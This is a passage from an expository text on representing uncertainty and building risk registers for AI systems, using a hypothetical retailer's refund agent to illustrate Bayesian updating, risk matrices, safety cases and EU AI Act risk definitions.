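### Ways to state the uncertainty, applied to one fault

Bartel traces the most common starting point to a 1981 article by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who defined risk through three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? For the retailer, one answer might be that an update makes the agent approve every claim, that this happens about once in ten years, and that it costs up to 200,000 euros with the barriers in place. A full description lists many such scenarios. Listing them separately keeps rare large losses distinct from frequent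 small ones, but readers could still mistake "once in ten years" for a rate the retailer has measured.

Kaplan and Garrick therefore also proposed giving a probability to each possible failure rate. The retailer's engineers could do this before launch, then revise the probabilities if two years pass without a large fault.

| How often large faults happen | Belief before launch | Belief after two clean years |
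|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 10% | 2% |
| Once in ten years | 40% | 39% |
| Once in a century | 50% | 59% |
| Average rate | once in 7 years | once in 16 years |

The revision follows Bayes' rule, which multiplies each belief by the chance of two clean years at that rate and then rescales the results to total 100%. The record nearly rules out one fault a year but barely helps distinguish one fault in ten years from one in a century. Before launch, the 10% belief in yearly faults accounts for over two thirds of the average, so the engineers should explain where that 10% came from. If they made it up, the calculation makes their guess look more precise than it is.

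With an interval, the engineers don't have to choose these percentages. They could say only that large faults happen between once a century and once a year, which gives the range of about 170 to 17,000 euros a month already worked out for the agent with its barriers. An extra barrier that prevented the whole loss would be worth buying at 100 euros a month and not at 20,000, whatever the true rate within that interval. At 5,000 euros, the interval would not settle whether to buy it.

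Intervals can also express doubt about a single probability. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, give the example of an AI model with a 25% to 50% chance of producing inaccurate information. The interval means that the evaluator considers inaccurate information at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as likely as heads in one toss.

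Evidence theory, a related method, lets people leave part of their belief uncommitted. Suppose the engineers assign 60% of their belief to "less than one large fault in ten years" and 10% to "more than one", and have no evidence either way for the other 30%. The chance that large faults are rarer than once in ten years is then between 60% and 90%. Fuzzy methods deal with vague words. They might treat one fault in five years as "rare" to a degree of 0.4, which helps people combine verbal judgements but does not measure how often faults happen.

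Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, found that probabilities are still the main way to represent uncertainty in practice. They also distinguish epistemic uncertainty from ignorance, which means not knowing the possible outcomes or their causes. None of the methods in the paper can give the likelihood of a fault that nobody has imagined.

The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven recommends reporting how good the evidence is alongside the estimate. Under criteria he published with Roger Flage in 2009, the strength of knowledge depends on whether the assumptions are reasonable, whether there is much reliable data, whether experts agree, and whether they understand the process. The retailer's estimate of 500 everyday errors a month would probably rate as strong. Its estimate of "one large fault in ten years" would rate as weak, because the retailer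 has little data and assumes that every update is much like the last. Wilson and colleagues stress that a weak rating is not a criticism of the analyst, since even a careful analyst may have little evidence to work with. A weak rating is a reason not to depend on the estimate, but it does not show whether the estimate is too high or too low, or by how much.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very unlikely" a chance of at most 10%. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high, depending on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. At a rate of one large fault in ten years, the chance of a fault in the next year is about 9.5%. The retailer could call such a fault "very unlikely, with low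 confidence". The panel would usually avoid that combination, because it generally uses likelihood terms for findings it holds with high confidence.

The panel's scale is also too coarse for very rare events. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%, so a chance of 1 in 200 and one of 1 in a billion get the same label.

### Two agents with the same average

The average alone can be a poor guide to containment. Suppose the retailer wants to stop agents from sending one customer's order history to another, and it has a choice of two agents. Agent A made this mistake 100 times in a million realistic tests, so its rate is close to 1 in 10,000. Agent B has a new safeguard. Its engineers are 90% sure that the safeguard works, which would reduce the rate to one in a million. They give a 10% chance that it doesn't, which would leave the rate at 1 in 1,000. The average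 for agent B is

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001009,

or almost exactly 1 in 10,000.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected errors in a month of 100,000 refunds | 10 | 0.1 if the safeguard works, 100 if it doesn't |
| Chance of no error in the first 3,000 refunds | 74% | 90% |
| Best response to an error in that period | Deal with it and carry on | Stop the agent |

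Agent A needs permanent arrangements, such as staff to notify roughly ten customers a month and money to compensate them. More testing would hardly change the estimate. Agent B needs a short trial that staff watch closely. If it makes an error in its first 3,000 refunds, the chance that the safeguard doesn't work rises from 10% to about 97%; otherwise it falls to about 0.5%.

The difference is even larger for an insurer that covers 100 retailers of this size. If they all use agent A, the insurer can expect about 1,000 errors a month and will rarely see fewer than 900 or more than 1,100. If they all use agent B, it will see either about 10 or about 10,000, because the safeguard works for all of them or for none. The insurer cannot spread that risk by signing up more retailers.

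### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Many AI evaluations leave out even ordinary statistical uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of fairness in AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of variability. Under a common legal rule, a tool is unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. A tool whose ratio averages 85% passes, but the chance that it falls below 80% in a given case depends on how much its results vary. In one of their illustrations, greater variability raised that chance by over 60% with the same average.

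*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying the reactor engineers' method to AI. Assessors trace paths from a model's abilities to harm in society and record their evidence and assumptions. They then place each risk in broad bands of likelihood and severity, which might each span a factor of ten. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

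Broad bands avoid some of the false precision of WASH-1400, but the uncertainty grows when assessors multiply the probabilities of several steps. Suppose a path to harm has three steps, and the highest plausible probability for each is ten times the lowest. The result is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 if the same gap in knowledge affects all three estimates, but a comparable range is only about a factor of 50 if the three uncertainties are independent. Assessors therefore have to consider whether their estimates share a source of error, as well as whether the barriers share a cause of failure.

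Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why AI is harder to analyse than a reactor. Engineers can divide a power system into parts such as generators and transformers, whose failure rates they know or can model, but they can't yet do this with a neural network. An AI system may also fail in new ways, and its behaviour can change after an update. Lewis and colleagues advised against calculating absolute probabilities without adequate data, though they allowed rough bounds. The AI framework is meant to produce absolute estimates, and its bands will be defensible only where assessors can explain why the true value should lie inside them.

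When data are missing, assessors often ask experts. In "Forecasting Existential Risks" (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a tournament in which specialists and people with excellent forecasting records exchanged arguments. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median forecaster gave 0.38%, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. The forecasts date from 2022, before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what either group would answer now. The disagreement is still informative, though, and averaging the two figures would hide it.

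Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median estimate for the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% under two wordings and 10% under a third, which was specifically about people losing control of AI. The forecasters' records come from questions settled within a few years. Nobody can check whether experts are good at estimating the chance of extinction, so these numbers are better evidence of what experts believe than of the risk.

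Developers can also present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument breaks the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. If a case requires 20 independent claims to all be true, and we are 99% confident in each, we can be only about 82% confident in the whole case.

Even high confidence in a safety case may not guarantee a low failure rate. Suppose we have confidence *c* that the rate is at most *y*. If we know nothing about the rate when the case is wrong, the average rate could be as high as

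*c* × *y* + (1 − *c*).

Suppose developers are 99% confident in an argument that a system's failure rate is one in a million. If they assume the system is certain to fail when the argument is wrong, the average failure rate is just over 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. To lower this average, they need evidence about how high the failure rate could be if the argument is wrong, or a barrier that would still work in that case.

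In "Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases" (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model could give cyberattackers little help. They found this difficult, but the attempt helped improve the argument. In "Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions" (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that a safety case may look convincing when nobody understands it, especially if AI wrote it under time pressure. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain and challenge the argument, and list what they do not understand. They tried the method on an imaginary robotics company and devised tests for decision-makers, but did not give the tests to anyone. The method is a promising way to expose weak knowledge, but there is no evidence yet that it leads to better decisions.

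### The case against numbers

Some engineers would rather not quantify rare failures. Ladkin (2005) concludes that no method can support claims of extremely low rates of dangerous failure, and that it is "best simply to give them up". Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect oppose assigning probabilities to design faults because they think it wastes resources and invites self-deception. A low estimate can also lead people to stop debating a risk too soon. Downer thinks nuclear power would probably be politically impossible if decision-makers considered catastrophic accidents at all.

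Littlewood and Strigini still prefer probabilities. Engineers who reject numbers usually recommend better working practices instead, but they cannot tell which practices are better without some idea of how often systems fail. A probability can also express how little anyone knows, as when an analysis gives only modest confidence that a flight computer meets its target. The two researchers count this as an advantage because regulators can then openly discuss whether to accept the risk.

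Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, so a company that does only what the standards require may miss a chance to reduce its risk.

The objections are much stronger against precise figures for failures that nobody has seen than against bounds, which may be all the retailer needs. Suppose the agent saves it 40,000 euros a month compared with clerks, after the agent's fee and the cost of everyday errors and the barriers. The agent is worth using if large faults cost less than that per month on average. The retailer can calculate what monthly probability of a large fault would change the decision, and how many months without one it would need to rule out a probability that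 high with 95% confidence.

| Most that a large fault can cost | Monthly chance at which the savings disappear | Clean months needed |
|---|---|---|
| €2,000,000 | 2% | about 150 |
| €200,000 | 20% | 14 |
| €50,000 | 80% | 2 |

The retailer could reach the last row by putting 50,000 euros in the agent's account four times a day and checking the payments before each refill. If the supplier updates the model every three months, this is the only row in which a single version could build up a long enough record before the supplier replaces it. The retailer would still not know how often large faults happen, but it would know enough to decide. The method requires a limit on the loss, so it cannot justify using a system whose worst failure has no known limit.

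## How a risk register is built for errors that will recur

The retailer's decision to use the agent rests on facts that can change, such as the payment account's balance and how many months have passed without a large fault. If nobody writes them down, an engineer who later doubles the balance won't know that the decision depended on it. Organisations keep such facts in a risk register, which the standards body ISO defines as a "record of information about identified risks". Staff use it to look up who is responsible for each risk, what that person is doing about it and how much risk remains.

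### An ordinary entry

The template in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a good example of an ordinary risk register. Each row describes one scenario. Staff estimate its likelihood and the harm it would do, and combine the two into an exposure rating. They then choose a response, estimate its cost, name an owner and track the status. They can also add the residual risk they expect after the response.

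A busy manager at the retailer might fill it in like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | The agent pays refunds that it should refuse |
| Likelihood | High |
| Impact | Medium |
| Exposure | High |
| Response | Hourly spending cap; clerks check refunds over €500 |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Residual risk | Medium |
| Status | Measures in place |

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar register for companies that develop advanced AI. Like the earlier one, it records an owner for each risk, the risk level before and after mitigation, and a plan with deadlines and resources. Its main addition is a set of measurable indicators, with a rule for what must happen when one reaches a certain value.

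### Indicators and what they trigger

A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for a risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skills. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Campos and colleagues set a threshold for each. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must also reach its own, or the developer must stop development until it does.

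In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity test, must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. That limit is the risk tolerance, a kind of risk acceptance criterion. Once a developer has set the tolerance and either the test score threshold or the security threshold, the other threshold follows. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to work out how much damage a given test score implies.

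The calculation is much easier for refunds. Suppose the retailer will tolerate 36,000 euros a month in everyday losses, which is its budget of 600 errors at 60 euros each. If the agent errs on a share *e* of refunds, and checks stop a share *c* of those errors before the money leaves, the retailer needs

100,000 × *e* × (1 − *c*) × 60 ≤ 36,000.

At its usual error rate of 0.5%, the retailer's refund agent needs no checks to stay within the limit. At 1%, checks must stop at least 40% of the errors, and at 2%, at least 70%. Suppose the agent passes doubtful refunds to clerks, who receive 80% of its errors and catch 70% of those. The clerks then stop 56% of all errors, which is enough at 1% but not at 2%. If the rate reached 2%, the retailer would have to improve the checks or give the agent less work.

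The retailer can use the number of errors that clerks find in their random audits as its risk indicator. Clerks should find about 15 a month at an error rate of 0.5% and 30 at 1%. With a threshold of 23, the retailer would raise a false alarm in about one month in 30 and notice a rise to 1% about 92% of the time. For its control indicator, it can use the share of planted wrong refunds that clerks catch.

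### Why recurring errors need a different entry

NIST defines likelihood as the probability that a scenario will occur. This works for a warehouse fire, which may or may not happen this year. But the agent is virtually certain to pay at least one wrong refund a month, whether it makes 50 errors or 5,000. If the retailer cut errors by 90%, from 5,000 a month to 500, the likelihood would still be "high", but an error rate would show the improvement.

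The manager's entry, "The agent pays refunds that it should refuse," also covers two different problems, a single mistake of 60 euros and a fault that empties the account. The manager took the likelihood from the first and chose a "medium" impact between the two, so the ratings don't accurately describe either problem.

Everyday errors and an occasional large loss can have the same exposure but need different treatment. NIST defines exposure as likelihood multiplied by impact, so the retailer's everyday errors come to 30,000 euros a month, the same as a 15% monthly chance of losing 200,000 euros. The retailer can pay for the everyday errors out of its takings, but it needs a reserve for the large loss, or a barrier that makes that loss smaller.

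Once the cap is working and the clerks have started their checks, the owner has finished every task in the entry and may change its status to closed, even though the agent will still make about 500 errors next month. NIST intends the process to be cyclical, with each response becoming the starting point for the next assessment, but an owner with other work to do has little reason to reopen a closed entry. An entry for recurring errors should stay open for as long as the agent is in use.

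### How a risk matrix can rank risks backwards

Many organisations turn likelihood and severity ratings into priorities with a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a priority such as "low" or "high" to each combination of ratings. Cox (2008) analysed these grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. Very different risks can get the same priority, and a smaller risk can get a higher priority than a larger one.

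*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example from Cox and his colleagues that uses an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks happen often enough to get the highest frequency rating. But a one-ounce leak counts as negligible, so the first machine gets a medium risk rating and the second a high one. Yet the first machine loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, over five times as much as the second.

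An assessor could avoid underrating small, repeated leaks by rating the amount that leaks in a week instead of the size of each leak. Wrong refunds also look negligible one at a time, and could be rated by their weekly total too.

Cox also found that matrices can be worse than guessing when likely risks tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. Suppose the retailer uses a grid in which a risk is "high" if its monthly probability is above 50% and its loss is above 50,000 euros, "medium" if only one of these is true, and "low" if neither is.

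| Risk | Monthly probability | Loss | Rating | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software restart makes the agent pay some refunds twice | 65% | €10,000 | Medium | €6,500 |
| Customers share a false story that the agent believes | 40% | €45,000 | Low | €18,000 |
| A large fault empties the account | 5% | €200,000 | Medium | €10,000 |

The risk with the lowest rating has the highest expected loss. If the manager tossed a coin to choose between it and either of the others, she would pick the larger risk half the time, but with the matrix she picks the smaller one in both comparisons. The retailer has a mixture of frequent small risks and rare large ones, which is common according to the blog Eight to Late (2009).

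Matrices also depend on who fills them in. Cox notes that two people can give the same risks opposite ratings. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that teams building AI systems have a reason to choose low ratings, because a high one may delay the launch or require expensive controls. They would replace the overall judgement with 64 checkable factors, such as whether anyone has tested the system for bias. This makes it harder to hide a problem, but the factors do not show how often the system will fail.

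Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu used data on tainted blood to examine Cox's concern. They accept that a matrix can help people discuss risks and separate the high ones from the low ones. The retailer could use a matrix in a first meeting, but it shouldn't use one to choose between a cap and an audit when it already has figures in euros.

Krisper would replace matrices with estimated ranges. He also objects to lowering a risk's score because people can detect it, since detection doesn't make a hazard less severe. That objection is weaker for the refund agent, because staff who detect a large fault within two hours can cancel every resulting payment. But a detection score of "3 out of 5" would hide this, whereas a detection time of two hours can be used directly to calculate the loss.

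### A fuller entry for the refund agent

Some newer registers for AI agents have more informative fields. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy agents, has staff assess likelihood and consequence under stated assumptions, name who makes the decision, and describe the remaining concerns and uncertainty. The entry below goes further, with separate columns for everyday errors and large faults because they need different responses. It combines ideas from several disciplines and does not come from any standard.

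| Field | Everyday errors | Large fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors per month | 500, costing €30,000 | Fewer than 0.1 |
| Largest loss the barriers allow | €500 for a refund that no clerk checks; no tight limit on the monthly total | €200,000 in a day |
| Barriers | Clerks check refunds over €500; daily audit | Daily account, hourly cap, four-hour delay, morning comparison of payments with returned goods |
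| Shared causes of failure | Clerks see the same tracking record as the agent | The cap and the delay run in the same payment software |
| Time to detect | Clerks never see most single errors; a tenfold rise takes a day or two | Two hours if the alarm works, otherwise the next morning |
| Time to undo | Days or weeks, if the customer agrees to repay | Minutes for payments still on hold; days or weeks for the rest |
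| Range of the estimate | 370 to 670 errors a month | Once a year to once a century |
| Strength of knowledge | Strong, if clerks recognise errors | Weak |
| Assumptions | Clerks catch nearly all the errors they audit; the kinds of refund stay the same | The agent can reach no other money; staff do the comparison before every refill |
| What would invalidate them | Clerks miss planted errors; a new kind of refund; a new model | A change to the agent's permissions, the account or the payment software |
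| Review trigger | 3 errors in one day's audit or 23 in a month's; any model update | Any payment alarm, missed comparison or model update |
| Who accepted the risk | Head of customer service, up to €36,000 a month, until the next model update | Finance director, up to €200,000 in a day, for three months |

The range of 370 to 670 errors comes from three months of audits, in which clerks found 46 errors in about 9,100 refunds. A longer record would give a narrower range, but it would include audits of the supplier's previous model.

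The estimate also depends on how many errors the clerks recognise. Suppose the retailer plants 100 wrong refunds and the clerks catch only 70. The 46 errors they found then suggest that there were about 66, and the estimate rises from 500 errors a month to about 720, costing 43,000 euros. That is above the 36,000 euros that the head of customer service accepted, so she has to reconsider. With the manager's original entry, the likelihood would have stayed "high" and she would not have had to reconsider.

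The row on shared causes is useful when someone wants to change a barrier. An engineer might propose dropping the daily account because the cap and the delay already limit the agent's payments. The row shows that one bad update to the payment software could disable both, leaving the account as the only working spending limit.

A model update triggers a review of both columns. In a trial, the new version handles 1% of refunds, about 33 a day, and clerks check every decision. If it is as good as the old version, they should find about five errors in the first month, and 12 or more would be strong evidence that it is worse. The trial is too short to improve the estimate for large faults.

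The last row has a name, an amount and an expiry date because people often accept a risk without knowing its size. The finance director should be the one to accept a loss of 200,000 euros, because it would come out of the company's reserves. If a later change raised the possible loss to 400,000, her acceptance would no longer cover it.

Customer records need a separate entry, because the people whom a leak harms are not the ones who accepted the risk.

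### Recording what the retailer does not know

Two proposals from 2026 overlap with this entry. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, starts from the fact that no one fully understands the AI systems that companies now rely on for security decisions. He sets six conditions for relying on partial understanding:

- The organisation states what its claims cover and what they assume.
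- People can inspect the evidence without relying on the system that produced it.
- Someone is responsible for each claim and decision.
- The remaining unknowns are visible.
- The people concerned can act on the information.
- Someone keeps it up to date as the system changes.

The fuller entry meets most of these conditions but has no place for specific unknowns. Dykstra would put them in a separate register, where each one leads to an action, such as more testing or less authority for the agent. The retailer might write, "Nobody has tested whether the cap works after the payment software restarts." Acceptance of an unknown can also expire. The retailer might accept this one for a week during an emergency, after which someone must test the cap or stop the agent.

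Dykstra also proposes a way to test the records themselves. An auditor deliberately makes a change that invalidates an assumption, then measures how long the organisation takes to notice. Suppose an engineer gives the agent access to the order database again. Staff who check permissions only in a quarterly review will take about 45 days on average to notice, while software that compares the agent's permissions with the register every night will detect the change in less than a day.

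Dykstra calls the proposal a framework, not a finished method, and leaves open how to measure most of it. The framework gives no way to calculate a loss, so the retailer would still need the figures in its own entry to decide how much to spend on closing a gap.

*The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (Assa, 2026) is about risk management in general, not AI. It distinguishes knowledge that an organisation has enough evidence to certify from working commitments, which the organisation acts on before it has that much evidence. For example, bank supervisors may prepare for a chain of bank failures long before they know that one will happen.

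This distinction applies to the entry's loss limits. The finance director can certify the daily limit of 200,000 euros once someone has tested the account, because the limit works even if nobody notices the fault. The retailer can plan on staff stopping the agent within two hours, but the director shouldn't guarantee it. Treating a large fault as certain is also a working commitment, because the retailer acts on the assumption without claiming it is true.

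Assa also explains why an organisation cannot list all its gaps in knowledge as ordinary risks. Suppose the cap is broken and nobody at the retailer knows. The retailer cannot know that "the cap is broken and we don't know it", because knowing the first half would make the second half false. Assa therefore wants a separate audit layer for claims that nobody has confirmed or ruled out. An auditor can write "nobody has confirmed that the cap works" without knowing whether it does.

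The same layer can include departments mistakenly relying on each other. Customer service may assume that finance has tested the cap, while finance assumes that the software supplier has. To prevent this, the retailer could record who last tested each barrier and when.

When a commitment turns out to be wrong, Assa separates cases where new evidence contradicts it from cases where the world has changed. If planted errors show that clerks miss 30% of wrong refunds, the retailer has probably been underestimating its losses for months and should correct its old figures as well as its forecast. If gift refunds raise the error rate after Christmas, the old figures were right at the time, and only the forecast needs to change.

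### Risks that never reach the register

A register holds only the risks that someone has thought of. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, compares three collections to look for systematic gaps: 37,401 mentions of risk by developers in the model descriptions they publish on the website Hugging Face, a repository of 967 risks named by researchers, and a database of 869 incidents.

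| Type of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of mentions) and about technical failures and limitations (37%). These made up 27% and 24% of the incidents, so these concerns were reasonable. But developers rarely mentioned deliberate misuse, even though fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents.

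The comparison doesn't show how likely each harm is. The incident database relies on news reports, which tend to miss slow harms such as rising inequality. A language model did much of the sorting, and it agreed with people on 84% of a sample of 50 developer risks. Even so, sorting errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 4% and 22% for malicious use.

The retailer's engineers could easily have the same blind spot. They know the agent can misread an order but may not think of customers sharing a story that gets refunds approved. If 1,000 people used the story in a month, the retailer would lose 60,000 euros. The error rate would rise to about 1.5%, and the daily audit would have about a 19% chance each day of raising the alarm. If the story also fooled the clerks, the audit would miss it. The retailer's fraud staff should therefore help write the register.

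Rules about what belongs in a register can also create gaps. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, suggests keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This excludes far-fetched risks, but it could also exclude a new kind of failure until it has happened to somebody. Campos and colleagues, by contrast, let a developer leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply, and they also require testers to search for new risks without a fixed list. Their rule is safer for a developer whose model could do great harm, but it would leave a retailer with a very long register.

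### Whether longer registers become paperwork

People who fill in many fields may stop thinking about what they write, and Rao and colleagues found good evidence of this. Of 64,116 model descriptions with a section on risks, about 85% had nothing substantial in that section. In nearly 53,000 descriptions, the developer had left the template's request for information unchanged. The share of descriptions with a risk section also fell, from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024.

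Most of those developers had little to lose by leaving the section blank. The retailer does pay for its own mistakes, but its managers may still copy last quarter's answers if nobody checks them. Campos and colleagues warn that risk management can become "purely performative" without regular independent checks. Dykstra also warns that managers may sign off on a register without knowing what uncertainty they are accepting.

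The retailer can limit the work by using the fuller entry only for errors that recur or could cause a severe loss. If it had 40 AI risks and spent two hours on each every month, the register would take 80 hours a month, or half of one person's job. Three full entries would take six hours. NIST suggests keeping the register short and putting assumptions and other details in a linked record. Software could fill in some fields, such as the number of errors found in audits and the agent's current permissions.

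A field is worth keeping only if a different answer would change what someone does. "Time to detect" is worth keeping because the retailer would lower the hourly cap if staff needed ten hours instead of two to detect an error. A paragraph on the company's commitment to responsible AI would not change any decision, so it can be left out. An auditor can also test a few entries each quarter, for instance by requesting a payment above the cap in the live system while ensuring that nobody receives the money if the cap fails.

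There is no direct evidence that the fuller entry would reduce losses. Cox also found little rigorous research on whether risk matrices improve decisions, although many organisations use them. But the retailer can check the fuller entry's forecasts against results, which it cannot do with a rating of "medium". If the forecast is 370 to 670 errors a month and the audits point to 1,200, either the estimate was wrong or something has changed, and the owner has to find out which.

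## How AI risk frameworks treat residual risk and uncertainty

The retailer keeps its register by choice, because the EU's AI Act reserves its detailed risk-management rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and refunds are not on the list of high-risk uses. The rules would probably apply if the retailer built an agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments, because the list covers assessments of creditworthiness. For refunds, it can draw on several voluntary standards and frameworks.

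Developers of the most powerful models face more demands than other developers. In both cases, someone has to accept the residual risk, and that person may not learn how uncertain the estimate of that risk is.

### The main frameworks side by side

ISO 31000, last revised in 2018, is guidance for any organisation and any kind of risk. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies it to AI, with more attention to people outside the organisation. Ziosi and colleagues note that existing ISO standards for AI mainly address systems with a narrow purpose, and that most of them predate the widespread use of general-purpose models.

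NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a profile for generative AI in 2024. Both are voluntary. The profile covers twelve risks, including "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucination. It warns that some risks of generative AI are unknown and that others are hard to estimate because people use the models in many ways.

The AI Act, which is binding law, defines risk in Article 3(2) as the probability of harm combined with its severity, nearly the same definition as in ISO/IEC Guide 51. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep reducing risks until the residual risk is "judged to be acceptable". Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must declare in the instructions for use.

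These two articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

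Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can show that they meet those duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The safety chapter covers "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. It applies to models, not to products built on them, so it might cover the retailer's supplier but would not cover the retailer.

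Many developers also published their own safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined twelve of them. California now requires large developers to publish such a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. The law makes the frameworks more binding, but a company can lower its risk of being fined by promising less.

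| Framework | What risk means | Who decides what is acceptable | Whether containment is required | Whether uncertainty must be stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | Effect of uncertainty on objectives | The organisation | No, it is one option among several | Recommended, with assumptions and limits of the method |
| NIST framework and profile | Probability of an event and size of its consequences, good or bad | The organisation, within the law | Recommended: systems should fail safely and staff should be able to switch them off | Recommended, with a record of risks that nobody can measure |
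| AI Act, high-risk systems | Probability and severity of harm | The provider, under supervision by authorities | Yes, where appropriate, for risks that design cannot remove | No explicit duty for risk estimates; providers must declare accuracy |
| Code of Practice | As in the AI Act | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Yes, if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable | Yes, in part, through safety margins and reports |
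| Developers' own frameworks | Usually a dangerous capability linked to severe harm | The company's leadership | Usually, once the model reaches a threshold | Varies by company |

### How one definition gives opposite results

Anyone applying the AI Act's definition of risk has to decide whose harm to count and over what period. Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on that choice. Suppose a chatbot has 20 million conversations a year, and one in 2 million leads to serious harm. The risk in any one conversation is very small, but about ten conversations a year lead to serious harm.

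| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A given conversation causes serious harm | 1 in 2 million |
| A person who has 100 conversations a year suffers serious harm that year | 1 in 20,000 |
| At least one person suffers serious harm during the year | over 99.99% |

All three figures are correct, but a provider could use the first to argue that the risk is negligible, and a regulator could use the last to argue that harm is almost certain. The expected number of serious harms, ten a year, is more useful than any of them for deciding what to do. The "high" likelihood in the retailer's original register entry had a similar weakness.

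Under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, a provider whose system falls in a listed area can avoid the high-risk rules if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk. The Act lists conditions that suggest a low risk, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. But Gil Gasiola and colleagues found no method for calculating risk in the Act's impact assessment or in the guidelines that followed, and they warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose the interpretation that suits them.

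Providers can also understate risk by testing too little. Suppose a system causes harm in 1 use in 1,000. If its provider tests it 300 times, there is a 74% chance that the tests will reveal no harm. If the provider then treats the observed frequency as the probability, it can report a risk of zero. With 3,000 tests, the chance of seeing no harm falls to 5%, so the provider has a reason to test less.

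The 95% upper bound reverses this incentive. It is about 1% after 300 tests without a failure and about 0.1% after 3,000, so a provider that tests more can report a lower risk. The Act does not require either figure. Gil Gasiola and colleagues recommend that assessors give estimates under several interpretations, which would at least make the choice visible.

The word "combination" is also open to interpretation. If it means multiplication, a 1 in 10 chance of 10,000 euros in damage is the same risk as a 1 in a million chance of 1 billion euros in damage. Gil Gasiola and colleagues argue that severity comes first in the Act, because it bans some practices however likely they are to cause harm. For example, it bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. Probability matters only for uses that are not banned.

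On this reading, the Act contains all three views of how to handle errors that cannot be eliminated. It bans practices that lawmakers considered intolerable. For high-risk systems, it requires developers to prevent risks through design where they can, then contain those that remain. It leaves most other systems alone because lawmakers judged that regulating them would do more harm than good.

Severity is hard to measure too, especially for harm to fundamental rights. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay a man 400 euros for unlawfully transferring his personal data, but damage to free speech or democracy has no similar price. Gil Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking such harms instead of pricing them. However, when errors recur, an assessor needs to know whether one severe harm outweighs a thousand mild ones, which a ranking cannot show.

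### Who sets the limit

In older dangerous industries, a public authority rather than the company usually sets the limit on acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of British nuclear regulators, who treat a yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

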